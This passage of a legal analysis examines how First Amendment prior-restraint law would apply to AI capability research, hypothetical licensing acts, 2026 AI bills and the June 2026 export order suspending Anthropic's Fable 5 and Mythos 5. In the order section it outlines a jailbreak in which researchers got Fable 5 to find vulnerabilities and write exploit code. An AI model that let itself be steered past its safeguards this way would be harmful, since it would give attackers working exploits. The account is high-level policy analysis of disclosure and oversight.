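The government would have the most difficulty proving that publication would cause harm. The AI Security Institute had already publicly reported that AI models can break into a hardened network, so a criminal would learn little from a second such report. Her paper would also help defenders. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after the institute's results came out. Those organisations could not have acted on the results if a court had suppressed them.

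The government might reply that attackers cannot yet use the best models freely, and that a delay would give defenders time. The length of that delay depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an estimate by the AI Security Institute that these models trail closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten. The institute cautioned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would match the most recent jumps in ability.

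The researcher can argue from these figures that attackers will probably have a comparable model within months whatever she publishes. The government can respond that even four months is long enough to repair many networks, and that Warren restrained an article because it might save another country time. But the gap between models does not show how much time an order would gain. The figures measure when a capability becomes available to anyone with a suitable computer, and suppressing her paper would not slow the people who build open models, because it does not explain how to build a better one.

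An order might also fail to prevent the harm. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether milder measures would work and how effective a ban on reporting evidence before a murder trial would be. According to Justia, Chief Justice Burger found that the lower courts had made little effort to examine the alternatives and that the ban was unlikely to achieve its purpose. Here the researcher could warn the model's developer privately, and the developer could strengthen the safeguards on its own service. An American judge's order would bind her and anyone acting with her, but would not stop a laboratory in London or Beijing from running a similar test and publishing the result. The injunction against *The Progressive* did not stop a newspaper from printing the key information, and in Boston the transit agency itself put the students' slides in the public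 court record.

On this evidence, the government should lose. It can probably prove a grave danger, but not that this paper would directly and immediately cause it, or that stopping one author from publishing would prevent it.

The government would have a better chance if it sought a narrower order. In the *Progressive* case it wanted to remove only certain technical passages, and Judge Warren saw no reason why the public needed them to debate nuclear policy. Suppose the researcher's paper included a complete, working attack on the control system of a named power grid, that nobody else had found the flaw, and that the operator could fix it in ten days. An order to withhold that passage for ten days would come much closer to the troopship example, because a reader could use the attack at once, the harm could be enormous, and the delay would protect people. She could still publish the rest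 of the paper on Friday, including her finding that the model had discovered the attack.

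## Laws that require permission to publish

A judge deciding whether to delay one passage for ten days can read it and weigh its danger. If Congress required every author in a field to get an official's permission before publishing, courts couldn't assess the law that way, because it would also apply to papers that nobody has written yet. They would look mainly at the official's powers: what standard he must apply, how long he may take, and who has to go to court if he refuses. Calling the law a prior restraint would not settle whether it is constitutional, since the Supreme Court said in 1957, in a passage that Fletcher quotes in *Bernstein*, that the phrase is not "a self-wielding sword".

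### The censor's deadline and the mayor's discretion

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state convicted him, although it agreed that the board would have licensed the film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Supreme Court reversed the conviction because of the board's procedure. If the board refused a licence, the exhibitor had to sue, and he could not show the film in the meantime. In the only reported appeal, the first court ruling took four months and final success took six. Justice Brennan thought many exhibitors would give up instead. He also thought that an official whose "business is to censor" would care less about free expression than a judge would. A licensing system for films therefore needs three safeguards:

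- **A deadline.** Within a short period fixed by law, the official must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
- **The burden on the censor.** The official, not the exhibitor, has to start the court case and prove that the film is unprotected.
- **A prompt ruling.** The court must decide quickly, and any ban before its decision may last only as long as the court needs.

The Court did not say how many days count as short. In a 1971 case about customs officers who seized pictures they suspected were obscene, it gave the officers 14 days to start a court case and the court 60 days to decide it.

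Deadlines do not help much if the official can refuse for any reason he likes. Lakewood, Ohio, required newspapers to get an annual permit from the mayor before putting newsracks on the pavement. He had to give a reason for refusing, but "not in the public interest" would have been enough. In *Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a newspaper could challenge this power without first applying for a permit. An editor who needs the mayor's approval every year may avoid criticizing him, and if the mayor does punish a critic, a court has no standard for checking his stated reason. A city may not let one official decide freely who gets newsracks, even if it may ban them altogether.

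Fletcher found evidence of the same pressure in the encryption business. She cited a 1996 National Research Council report in which software vendors said they were at the mercy of the export regulators and so had good reason not to complain about them publicly. An AI laboratory that needs the same agency's approval for every paper would have a similar reason not to criticize the agency publicly.

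### Looser rules for shops, parks and government secrets

The Supreme Court has relaxed *Freedman* where officials do not judge what anyone says. Dallas required sexually oriented businesses to get a licence, which depended partly on building inspections. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), Justice O'Connor's lead opinion required a deadline for the licensing decision and prompt access to a court, but did not require the city to start the court case. She reasoned that the inspectors were not reviewing films or books, and that someone who wants to open a shop has more reason to sue than an exhibitor has over one film. Dallas still lost on the deadline, because its inspectors could delay a licence indefinitely.

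A scientific paper resembles the single film, because a researcher with several other projects may well drop one paper rather than sue a federal agency. O'Connor's reason for relaxing the rule therefore does not apply to such a researcher.

In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court considered a Chicago rule that required a permit for park events of more than fifty people. Officials had up to 28 days to decide and could refuse only on listed grounds, such as a clash with another booking. A group that wanted to hold rallies for legalising marijuana argued that the city had to follow *Freedman*. The justices unanimously disagreed, holding that a content-neutral permit rule needs only standards clear enough to guide the official and let a court check the decision.

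Government lawyers would like to treat AI licensing like park permits. They would have a reasonable argument if the law covered every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, though a researcher could reply that a safety test examines what the model writes. The argument would be weak for a law that covered papers on how AI models break into networks, because an official would have to read each paper to decide whether it needs a licence and whether to grant one.

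Twitter wanted to publish the exact number of national-security demands for user data that it had received in the second half of 2013. The law let companies publish approximate ranges, but the FBI said the exact figures were classified. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and upheld the restriction after considering classified evidence. It also held that the government did not have to provide *Freedman*'s safeguards, because Twitter knew the figures only through its dealings with the government and the restriction was therefore not an ordinary censorship scheme.

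The researcher in the example release discovered the model's hacking ability through her own experiments, so an agency could not rely on *Twitter* to review her paper. If officials had given her classified test results to help her design the experiments, the government could probably make her keep those results secret, but not her own. The two kinds of information might become hard to separate at a company where government evaluators worked beside the staff, as one bill now before Congress proposes.

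### What export law already leaves alone

Export rules are the licensing system that American researchers are most likely to encounter. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that revealing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. A professor in Ohio could in principle export controlled technology by explaining it to a student from Brazil.

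Two exclusions in the EAR prevent most conflicts with the First Amendment. One of them, section 734.7, excludes unclassified technology and software that someone has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting on a public website or presenting at an open conference counts. The section also covers a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign colleague, editor or reviewer with the aim of publishing it. Nobody has to approve the publication first. The *Harvard Law Review* essay describes this exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into the rules, and compares it to Congress's rule that economic sanctions may not restrict "informational materials".

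Section 734.8 excludes the results of fundamental research, meaning research that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must be free to publish, and must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. A sponsor may still check a manuscript for its own confidential information or for patent problems. But if a researcher agrees to let a company block her results on security grounds, she may lose the exclusion, and before publication she might need a licence to discuss any controlled technology in the work with a foreign colleague. So a voluntary review meant to make research safer can bring an unpublished draft under government control. Once she publishes, section 734.7 applies and she no longer needs a licence to discuss the published work.

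All four items in the example release would normally fall outside the EAR once the researcher posted them for anyone to download. The EAR currently has no special category for model weights. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created one, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025.

But the Commerce Department wrote these exclusions and can narrow them. It has done so for some encryption software, which stays subject to export controls even after publication unless the publisher meets extra conditions. In 2020 it also kept control over files ready to make a gun on a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine, even if someone has posted them online. It could write a similar exception for jailbreak prompts or for weights with the safeguards removed. A court would then have to decide the questions the government avoided when it relaxed its encryption rules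 in 2000.

The State Department's arms-export rules are stricter. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, on how they applied to cryptography. It concluded that the rules were unconstitutional so far as they required government permission to disclose cryptographic ideas developed by private scientists. The rules gave officials no clear standard and did not provide for prompt review by a court. The office said that a system of review before publication might be valid if it had precise guidelines and proper procedural safeguards. Courts do not have to follow the office's advice, and the State Department was still applying the rules to Bernstein's work in the 1990s.

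The two sets of rules also treat the internet differently. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that the EAR count information on a public website as published, while the arms rules exempt information as "public domain" only if it became public in one of several listed ways, such as through bookshops, libraries or fundamental research at universities. In 2015 the State Department said its rules required approval before anyone put controlled technical data into the public domain.

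Stagg, a New York law firm, challenged that requirement because it wanted to give presentations using technical data from public sources. In *Stagg v. Department of State* (2016), a federal trial judge refused to suspend the requirement while the case continued, and the Second Circuit affirmed, largely because of the possible harm to national security. A refusal at that stage does not decide whether a rule is constitutional, but an author may have to stay silent for years while she waits for a ruling.

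This could affect some capability research. According to the *Just Security* article, the Law Reform Institute asked AI models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about weapons. Every model produced information that the arms rules would probably control in at least one category. The institute did not name the categories, so that readers could not use its findings as a guide. If the researcher ran a similar test and wanted to publish one of the answers as evidence, the EAR would not stop her from posting it online, but the State Department could argue that she needed its permission.

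Most papers on AI and hacking contain nothing on the arms list. For them, a system of permission to publish would need new law.

### Two invented statutes

A hypothetical "Hold Act" passed by Congress would require authors to submit any paper on dangerous AI capabilities to an agency, which could hold the paper while it considers whether publication is "consistent with national security". The Act would set no deadline and would not let the author go to court.

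The researcher could challenge the Hold Act without submitting her paper, because *Lakewood* allows a facial challenge to a law that gives an official this much discretion over speech. She would very probably win. The Act's standard is almost the same as the one Fletcher rejected in *Bernstein*, and the Act has none of the safeguards required by *Freedman*. The agency could not fix this by promising to work quickly. *Thomas* would not help the government, because the agency has to read each paper. *Twitter* would not help it either, because the researcher did not learn her results from the government.

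A hypothetical "Thirty-Day Act" tries to avoid these faults. It applies only to a working method, not already public, for taking control of a power grid, a water system or a hospital network, or for making a pathogen on a published list. The agency has 30 days to read the paper. If it does nothing, the author may publish. If it objects, it must ask a court for an order and prove its case, and the court must rule within 20 days.

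Suppose the researcher decides that her jailbreak prompts might count as such a method and submits them on 1 March. The agency must go to court by 31 March, and the judge must rule by 20 April. She would wait at most 50 days, fewer than the 74 that the Supreme Court allowed in the customs case. But the agency has 30 days to go to court, while customs officers had only 14. The government would argue that experts need longer to test an attack than an officer needs to look at a photograph. She would reply that most authors will wait 30 days for nothing, because the agency will object to very few papers.

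Her paper is easier to classify because it does not explain how to repeat the attack, so the Act does not apply to it. A cautious author might still submit such a paper or remove a paragraph. Precise definitions make this less likely but don't prevent it, because the author has to apply them to her own work and faces a penalty if she gets it wrong.

The Thirty-Day Act resembles the kind of review that the 1978 memorandum described as possibly valid. It could still be unconstitutional, because good procedure does not give the government a lawful reason to stop a paper. Maryland's board could refuse to license an obscene film because the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, and *Freedman* only required a court to decide quickly whether a film was obscene. There is no equivalent category for research that could help an attacker. In court, the agency would presumably have to meet something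 like Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case.

A judge might block publication of a ready-to-use attack on a power grid, but in most other cases the agency should lose. The researcher's lawyers could therefore challenge the whole Act, arguing that it makes every author wait for a review that will seldom find anything the government may suppress. The Supreme Court has accepted licensing with these safeguards for films, but it has never approved such a system for scientific papers by private authors who have signed no secrecy agreement. The Thirty-Day Act would be much more likely to survive than the Hold Act, but a court could still strike it down.

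### The proposals of late 2026

The main AI bills now before Congress regulate models, so none resembles either invented statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The FRONTIER Act dates from July, and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. A fourth proposal leaked in October; it was a confidential draft that the AI company Anthropic had shown to lawmakers.

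| Proposal | Checks on a model | Power to block it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations verify it | Nobody may release it without approval |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations verify it, with no binding federal safety standards | Government may block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators inside the company test it before internal or external use, against government standards | The Commerce Secretary may block its release |
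| Anthropic's draft | Registered independent evaluators test it periodically | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk |

None of the four appears to require anyone to get permission to publish a paper. For example, the July bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so publishing a paper about such a model is not deployment. Sharing a model mainly so that others can evaluate it does not count as deployment either, which protects much ordinary safety research.

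The researcher's altered weights come closer to being covered. If the original model was large enough, her copy is probably still a frontier model, and posting it publicly looks like deployment. But the July bill's duties to publish a safety framework and undergo audits apply only to developers with revenues above $50 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A university researcher who modifies somebody else's model is far below those thresholds. A law that required approval for every release of a powerful model, whoever released it, would affect her much more. Whether the MONITOR Act would do so depends on how it defines who needs approval.

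Under the July bill, if the researcher published a complete attack, a model that later repeated it might also count as less dangerous. The bill defines catastrophic risk partly by whether the help a model gives with a weapon is "not publicly available", and it excludes information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere. The bill would not forbid her to publish, but officials might come to see her papers as a complication.

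The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating research itself. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Such a ban would restrict which experiments a company may run but not what it may say about them, and a court would probably treat running an experiment as conduct. Most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The bill's sponsors promise both "targeted emergency authority" and due process (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

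How much procedure these bills need depends on whether releasing a model is speech. If weights are not speech, *Freedman* does not apply, and Congress can license them much as it licenses aircraft. If they are, the MONITOR Act is a licensing scheme for speech, and *Freedman* applies. Mark and Scher call such approval an "administrative prior restraint" and expect it to survive because the process would protect developers from arbitrary treatment. The process will do that only if Congress writes the protections into the law. A firm deadline, specific grounds for refusal and a quick appeal to a judge would burden the government little and make the scheme much easier to defend. The main difficulty is that testing a powerful model may take longer than watching a film, and officials who are running out of time may refuse a model they do not yet understand.

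Anthropic's draft follows *Freedman* most closely, because the government has to go to court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), to meet the draft's threshold a model must pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

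Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft arguably makes it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic has since promised to rewrite part of the draft. The First Amendment gives Hashim's criticism some support. The draft's requirement to prove imminent disaster to a judge is close to what the Pentagon Papers case demands before the government may stop a newspaper from publishing, so the draft would give models almost as much protection as the Constitution gives journalism. Congress would have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard to block the researcher's paper, but probably not to block a file of weights.

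### The duty to hand over the work

A licensing law makes people submit information to the government as well as wait for its decision. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak, and the main recent test of that limit for AI is California's AB 2013. It requires developers to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. Elon Musk's company xAI sued when the law took effect in early 2026.

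On 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block AB 2013 while the case continued. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests he could have applied. Strict scrutiny usually applies to laws that require people to say certain things. A form of intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" disclosures if they are reasonably related to a substantial public interest and not too burdensome.

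Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they help customers compare AI models. But he did not apply *Zauderer*, since the Supreme Court has mostly used it for misleading advertisements. He chose intermediate scrutiny and said it was too early to tell whether California had demanded more than it needed. Bernal ruled for California but warned that xAI might still win the case. The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

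The bills in Congress would require more than facts about data. The July House text of the FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to publish how it identifies catastrophic risks and decides whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that courts accept required facts more readily than required opinions. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks they pose to children, partly because it forced businesses to give opinions about harmful content. But the same court upheld a required warning about mobile phone radiation, which took no side in a heated political dispute. A safety framework falls somewhere between these examples, because the developer has to make judgements but doesn't have to repeat the government's.

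The researcher would have a stronger objection than a company to a law that made her publish a government warning at the top of her paper. She isn't selling anything in the paper, so a court would have little reason to treat it as commercial speech, and would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny.

Requiring a researcher to send her manuscript privately to an agency is less like forced speech, since no reader would think she had said something she did not believe. The closest precedent may be *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down a California rule that made charities give the state a confidential list of their major donors. California collected the names from tens of thousands of charities but seldom used them to investigate fraud. A law that required researchers to submit every manuscript on AI capabilities so that an agency could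 find a few dangerous ones would have a similar weakness. But the case was about donors' privacy, and a court might not extend it to papers that researchers intend to publish anyway.

When the researcher must send the agency a copy of her paper matters more than whether she must send one. If she had to send it on the day she posted the paper, the agency could warn hospitals or ask the developer to fix its model without making her readers wait. A requirement to send it 30 days before posting and stay silent until the period ended would be a prior restraint.

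## The 2026 export order against two AI models

Congress has not passed any of these bills, but in June 2026 the government took two AI models off the market under existing export rules. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. He relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which Bernstein and Junger had challenged. Anthropic turned both models off for everyone within hours and restored them on 1 July.

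Anthropic had released the models three days before the letter. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The public could use Fable 5, which blocked most cybersecurity work, while a small number of trusted organisations could use the less restricted Mythos 5 to defend networks. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick had not forbidden Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so Americans lost access too.

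### How serious was the jailbreak?

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary.

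The government's account comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, quotes him as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls "reluctantly" after Amodei refused.

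Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It said the flaws were minor and already known. It later gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

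These tests are the most specific public evidence about the jailbreak, though Anthropic had an interest in the result and its first statement did not mention the exploit code. The government has published no technical findings of its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reports. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to another Commerce office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, that office's researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong, both before and after the repair. Anthropic has the stronger case on the public evidence.

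Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report had a single source, and Anthropic said that nobody had raised the matter with it.

Hoefer also points out that the two sides applied different tests. Anthropic asked whether Fable 5 gave attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. The government may have asked only whether the model had a dangerous ability. Hoefer takes the government's test seriously because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. In a First Amendment case, however, a judge applying Justice Stewart's standard from the Pentagon Papers case would have to use Anthropic's test, because an order cannot prevent a harm that other models make equally possible.

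### A licence requirement by private letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department sends privately to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American makers of chips and chipmaking equipment. A typical letter might require a manufacturer to get a licence to supply one Chinese customer, whereas Lutnick's applied to every foreign person in the world.

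The department did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it on 16 June. The letter's main requirement was that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export of either model, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report. Lutnick also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the Reuters report in Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

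He cited two legal powers. Section 744.22 of the EAR lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the 2018 power before.

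Section 744.22 doesn't fit the order well, because a risk from Chinese or Russian spies doesn't explain why Canadians needed a licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its fear. But the firm found no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide requirement.

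The department's procedure under the 2018 Act is also open to question. In a letter of 18 June (Representative Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026), four House members asked whether the department had followed the Act's requirements for public notice and consultation between agencies. Kessler later confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order. He said that "is informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

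### Does using a hosted model export anything?

The department can require a licence only for an export or a similar transfer. Under the EAR, sending a controlled item abroad is an export. Revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States can also count, as a "deemed export". This rule could apply to a professor in Ohio who reveals such material to a Brazilian student.

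Using Fable 5 is different from listening to the professor. When a programmer in Toronto types a question, a computer in the United States runs the model and sends back an answer. The programmer never sees the weights or the source code. Harvard Law Review therefore considers it "a considerable stretch" to say that Anthropic has released the model to him. Under the department's 2016 rule, potential access to technology is not a release. According to Mayer Brown, the department also issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 concluding that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

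The government might reply that a foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights, through distillation, which means sending the model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a chatbot one.

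Rozenshtein suggests another argument for the government. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might itself be an export. That could justify requiring a licence for some answers, but Lutnick's letter covered whole models, including their answers to unrelated requests such as translating a menu.

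Export law applies most clearly to Anthropic's foreign engineers who work directly with the weights. Rozenshtein warns that banning even these engineers could shut out some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic keeps its model weights secret. If it had let anyone download and share them, they would probably have fallen outside the EAR as published technology. According to *Harvard Law Review*, the company could plausibly have claimed that exclusion anyway, because so many people used Fable 5. That claim seems weak, because users can ask the model questions but cannot copy or share it.

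### The Legion lawsuit

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer in San Jose, sued the government in Washington, DC. The company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its product on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, the company asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Its complaint described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Anthropic was not a party to the case.

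Legion's reported claims were statutory. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion said the government had exceeded what three laws allow: the Export Control Reform Act; the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which authorises economic sanctions; and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. MLex mentions no First Amendment claim. Rasser adds that Legion invoked the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. The Supreme Court had struck down the administration's emergency tariffs on the basis of that doctrine in February, Rasser notes.

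The closest Legion came to a free-speech argument was its claim that the Berman Amendment, which exempts informational materials from economic sanctions, covered the models or their answers. A chatbot's written answer looks more like informational material than a machine part does. But Lutnick had relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such exemption, so the argument would have mattered only if the government had fallen back on its sanctions power. Legion seems to have raised it to prevent that, since it said the order exceeded "every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest".

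No judge ruled on these issues. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. The dispute lasted only weeks, while Bernstein's lawsuit took more than eight years to end in much the same way.

### How Anthropic got the models back

Anthropic negotiated, with its technical staff meeting officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let the company give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

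Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding work more often.

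Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) quotes Lutnick on working with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". No statute requires a developer to get this approval, and the President's order of 2 June had made testing before release voluntary. In a letter that Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published in August, five senators complained that the parties had settled the matter "outside of public view". They asked what opportunity a company would have to answer the evidence against it or to appeal.

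Anthropic did sue over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and in August a federal judge held that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism (Huamani, 2026). But a lawsuit over the June order might have kept both models offline for months, while officials could let them back online with one letter. Cinema owners faced a similar choice under the film censorship law in *Freedman*.

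### Prior restraint or export law?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) compares the order with the old encryption controls and argues that restricting access to AI models raises the same speech concerns. The procedures are alike. Lutnick required advance permission until further notice, and members of Congress were left asking what a licence would depend on. If he had sent the same letter about a research paper, a court would very probably have struck it down.

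But he restricted a product, and a prior restraint has to forbid a communication. Nobody stopped Amazon or Anthropic from discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic described it publicly on the evening the letter arrived, and two days later more than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. So the order resembles the encryption rules only if a model's answers are speech, or if people have a right to read them. Barthold's view of listeners' rights would favour the users, and Salib's would favour the government.

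Even a court that applied only intermediate scrutiny should have had trouble with the order's breadth. The government cut off all foreign users, including those who used the models for essays, translations and homework, to keep exploit code from foreign spies. Americans who lost access would make sympathetic plaintiffs, though the government would answer that Anthropic had chosen to cut them off.

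SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint*, an essay written with help from Fable 5, applies the label "prior restraint" to the repaired model instead of the shutdown. The essay argues that officials helped decide in private what Fable 5 will refuse to write, and that users cannot tell which refusals the government wanted. This is a fair complaint about secrecy but a weaker legal claim, because a person whom Fable 5 refuses can still write and publish the same text without it, and the essay concedes that speech was never the target.

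The case for the order as ordinary export law is also only partly convincing. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the government's view that it should stop a dangerous export first and settle the technical merits later. That view would make sense for a brief order about the weights, or about users in the countries that section 744.22 names, but the order Lutnick sent probably exceeded his powers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and even then he doubted that remote use of a model was an export.

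The two descriptions can both be true. The panel majority in *Bernstein* found that the encryption rules were a prior restraint without suggesting that officials had misapplied export law. But if an official has exceeded his statutory powers, a judge can strike down his order for that reason without deciding the First Amendment question, which is probably what would have happened if Legion had won.

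The department could not simply send the same kind of letter to stop the researcher in the example release from posting her work. Section 744.22 applies only to items subject to the EAR, and her files would fall outside the EAR once she published them. Before then, the department might try to use a letter to stop her from sharing the modified weights with a foreign colleague. She could also lose access to the model she was studying. Britain's AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's models in June when the order cut off its access. If her own jailbreak report led to a similar order, she could still publish the report, but other researchers could not check it until access to the model was restored.

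## Review by labs, journals and conferences, and government pressure behind it

Orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline on 12 June 2026 are rare. When a finding about a dangerous AI capability stays unpublished, it is usually because a manager, editor or conference chair held it back. These people don't normally work for the government, so the First Amendment does not restrict them. That can change if an official has threatened them. The government can also gain a say over a manuscript by paying for the research, or by having the author sign an agreement beforehand.

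### Who decides what appears

An AI company decides whether its researchers can publish their work, which it usually owns. Its reasons for refusing are often mixed, and it does not have to explain them, so a researcher whose paper is stuck in review may never learn whether the obstacle is safety or competition. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages during 2019, citing concerns about misuse. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months, largely to protect its commercial lead.

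Companies also check work they publish together. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI and Google, says on its *AI-Cyber Workstream* page that experts review all of the group's material on AI and cyber threats before publication, partly to look for information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone do harm.

At NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, a reviewer who thinks a paper could cause harm can refer it to separate ethics reviewers, who advise the programme chairs. The chairs make the decision. A rejected author loses some prestige but few readers, since most AI researchers post their papers on a public website. Journals have a similar policy. In 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and several other journals agreed that they would occasionally change or refuse a paper if the likely harm outweighed the benefit.

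An outsider who finds a jailbreak has to deal with the developer's disclosure rules. Most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Anthropic now accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without a confidentiality agreement. It pays nothing, but the finder may warn other developers and may publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. This gives the company some influence over the publication date, and possibly much more influence if the two sides cannot agree on one.

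### A scale for grading jailbreaks

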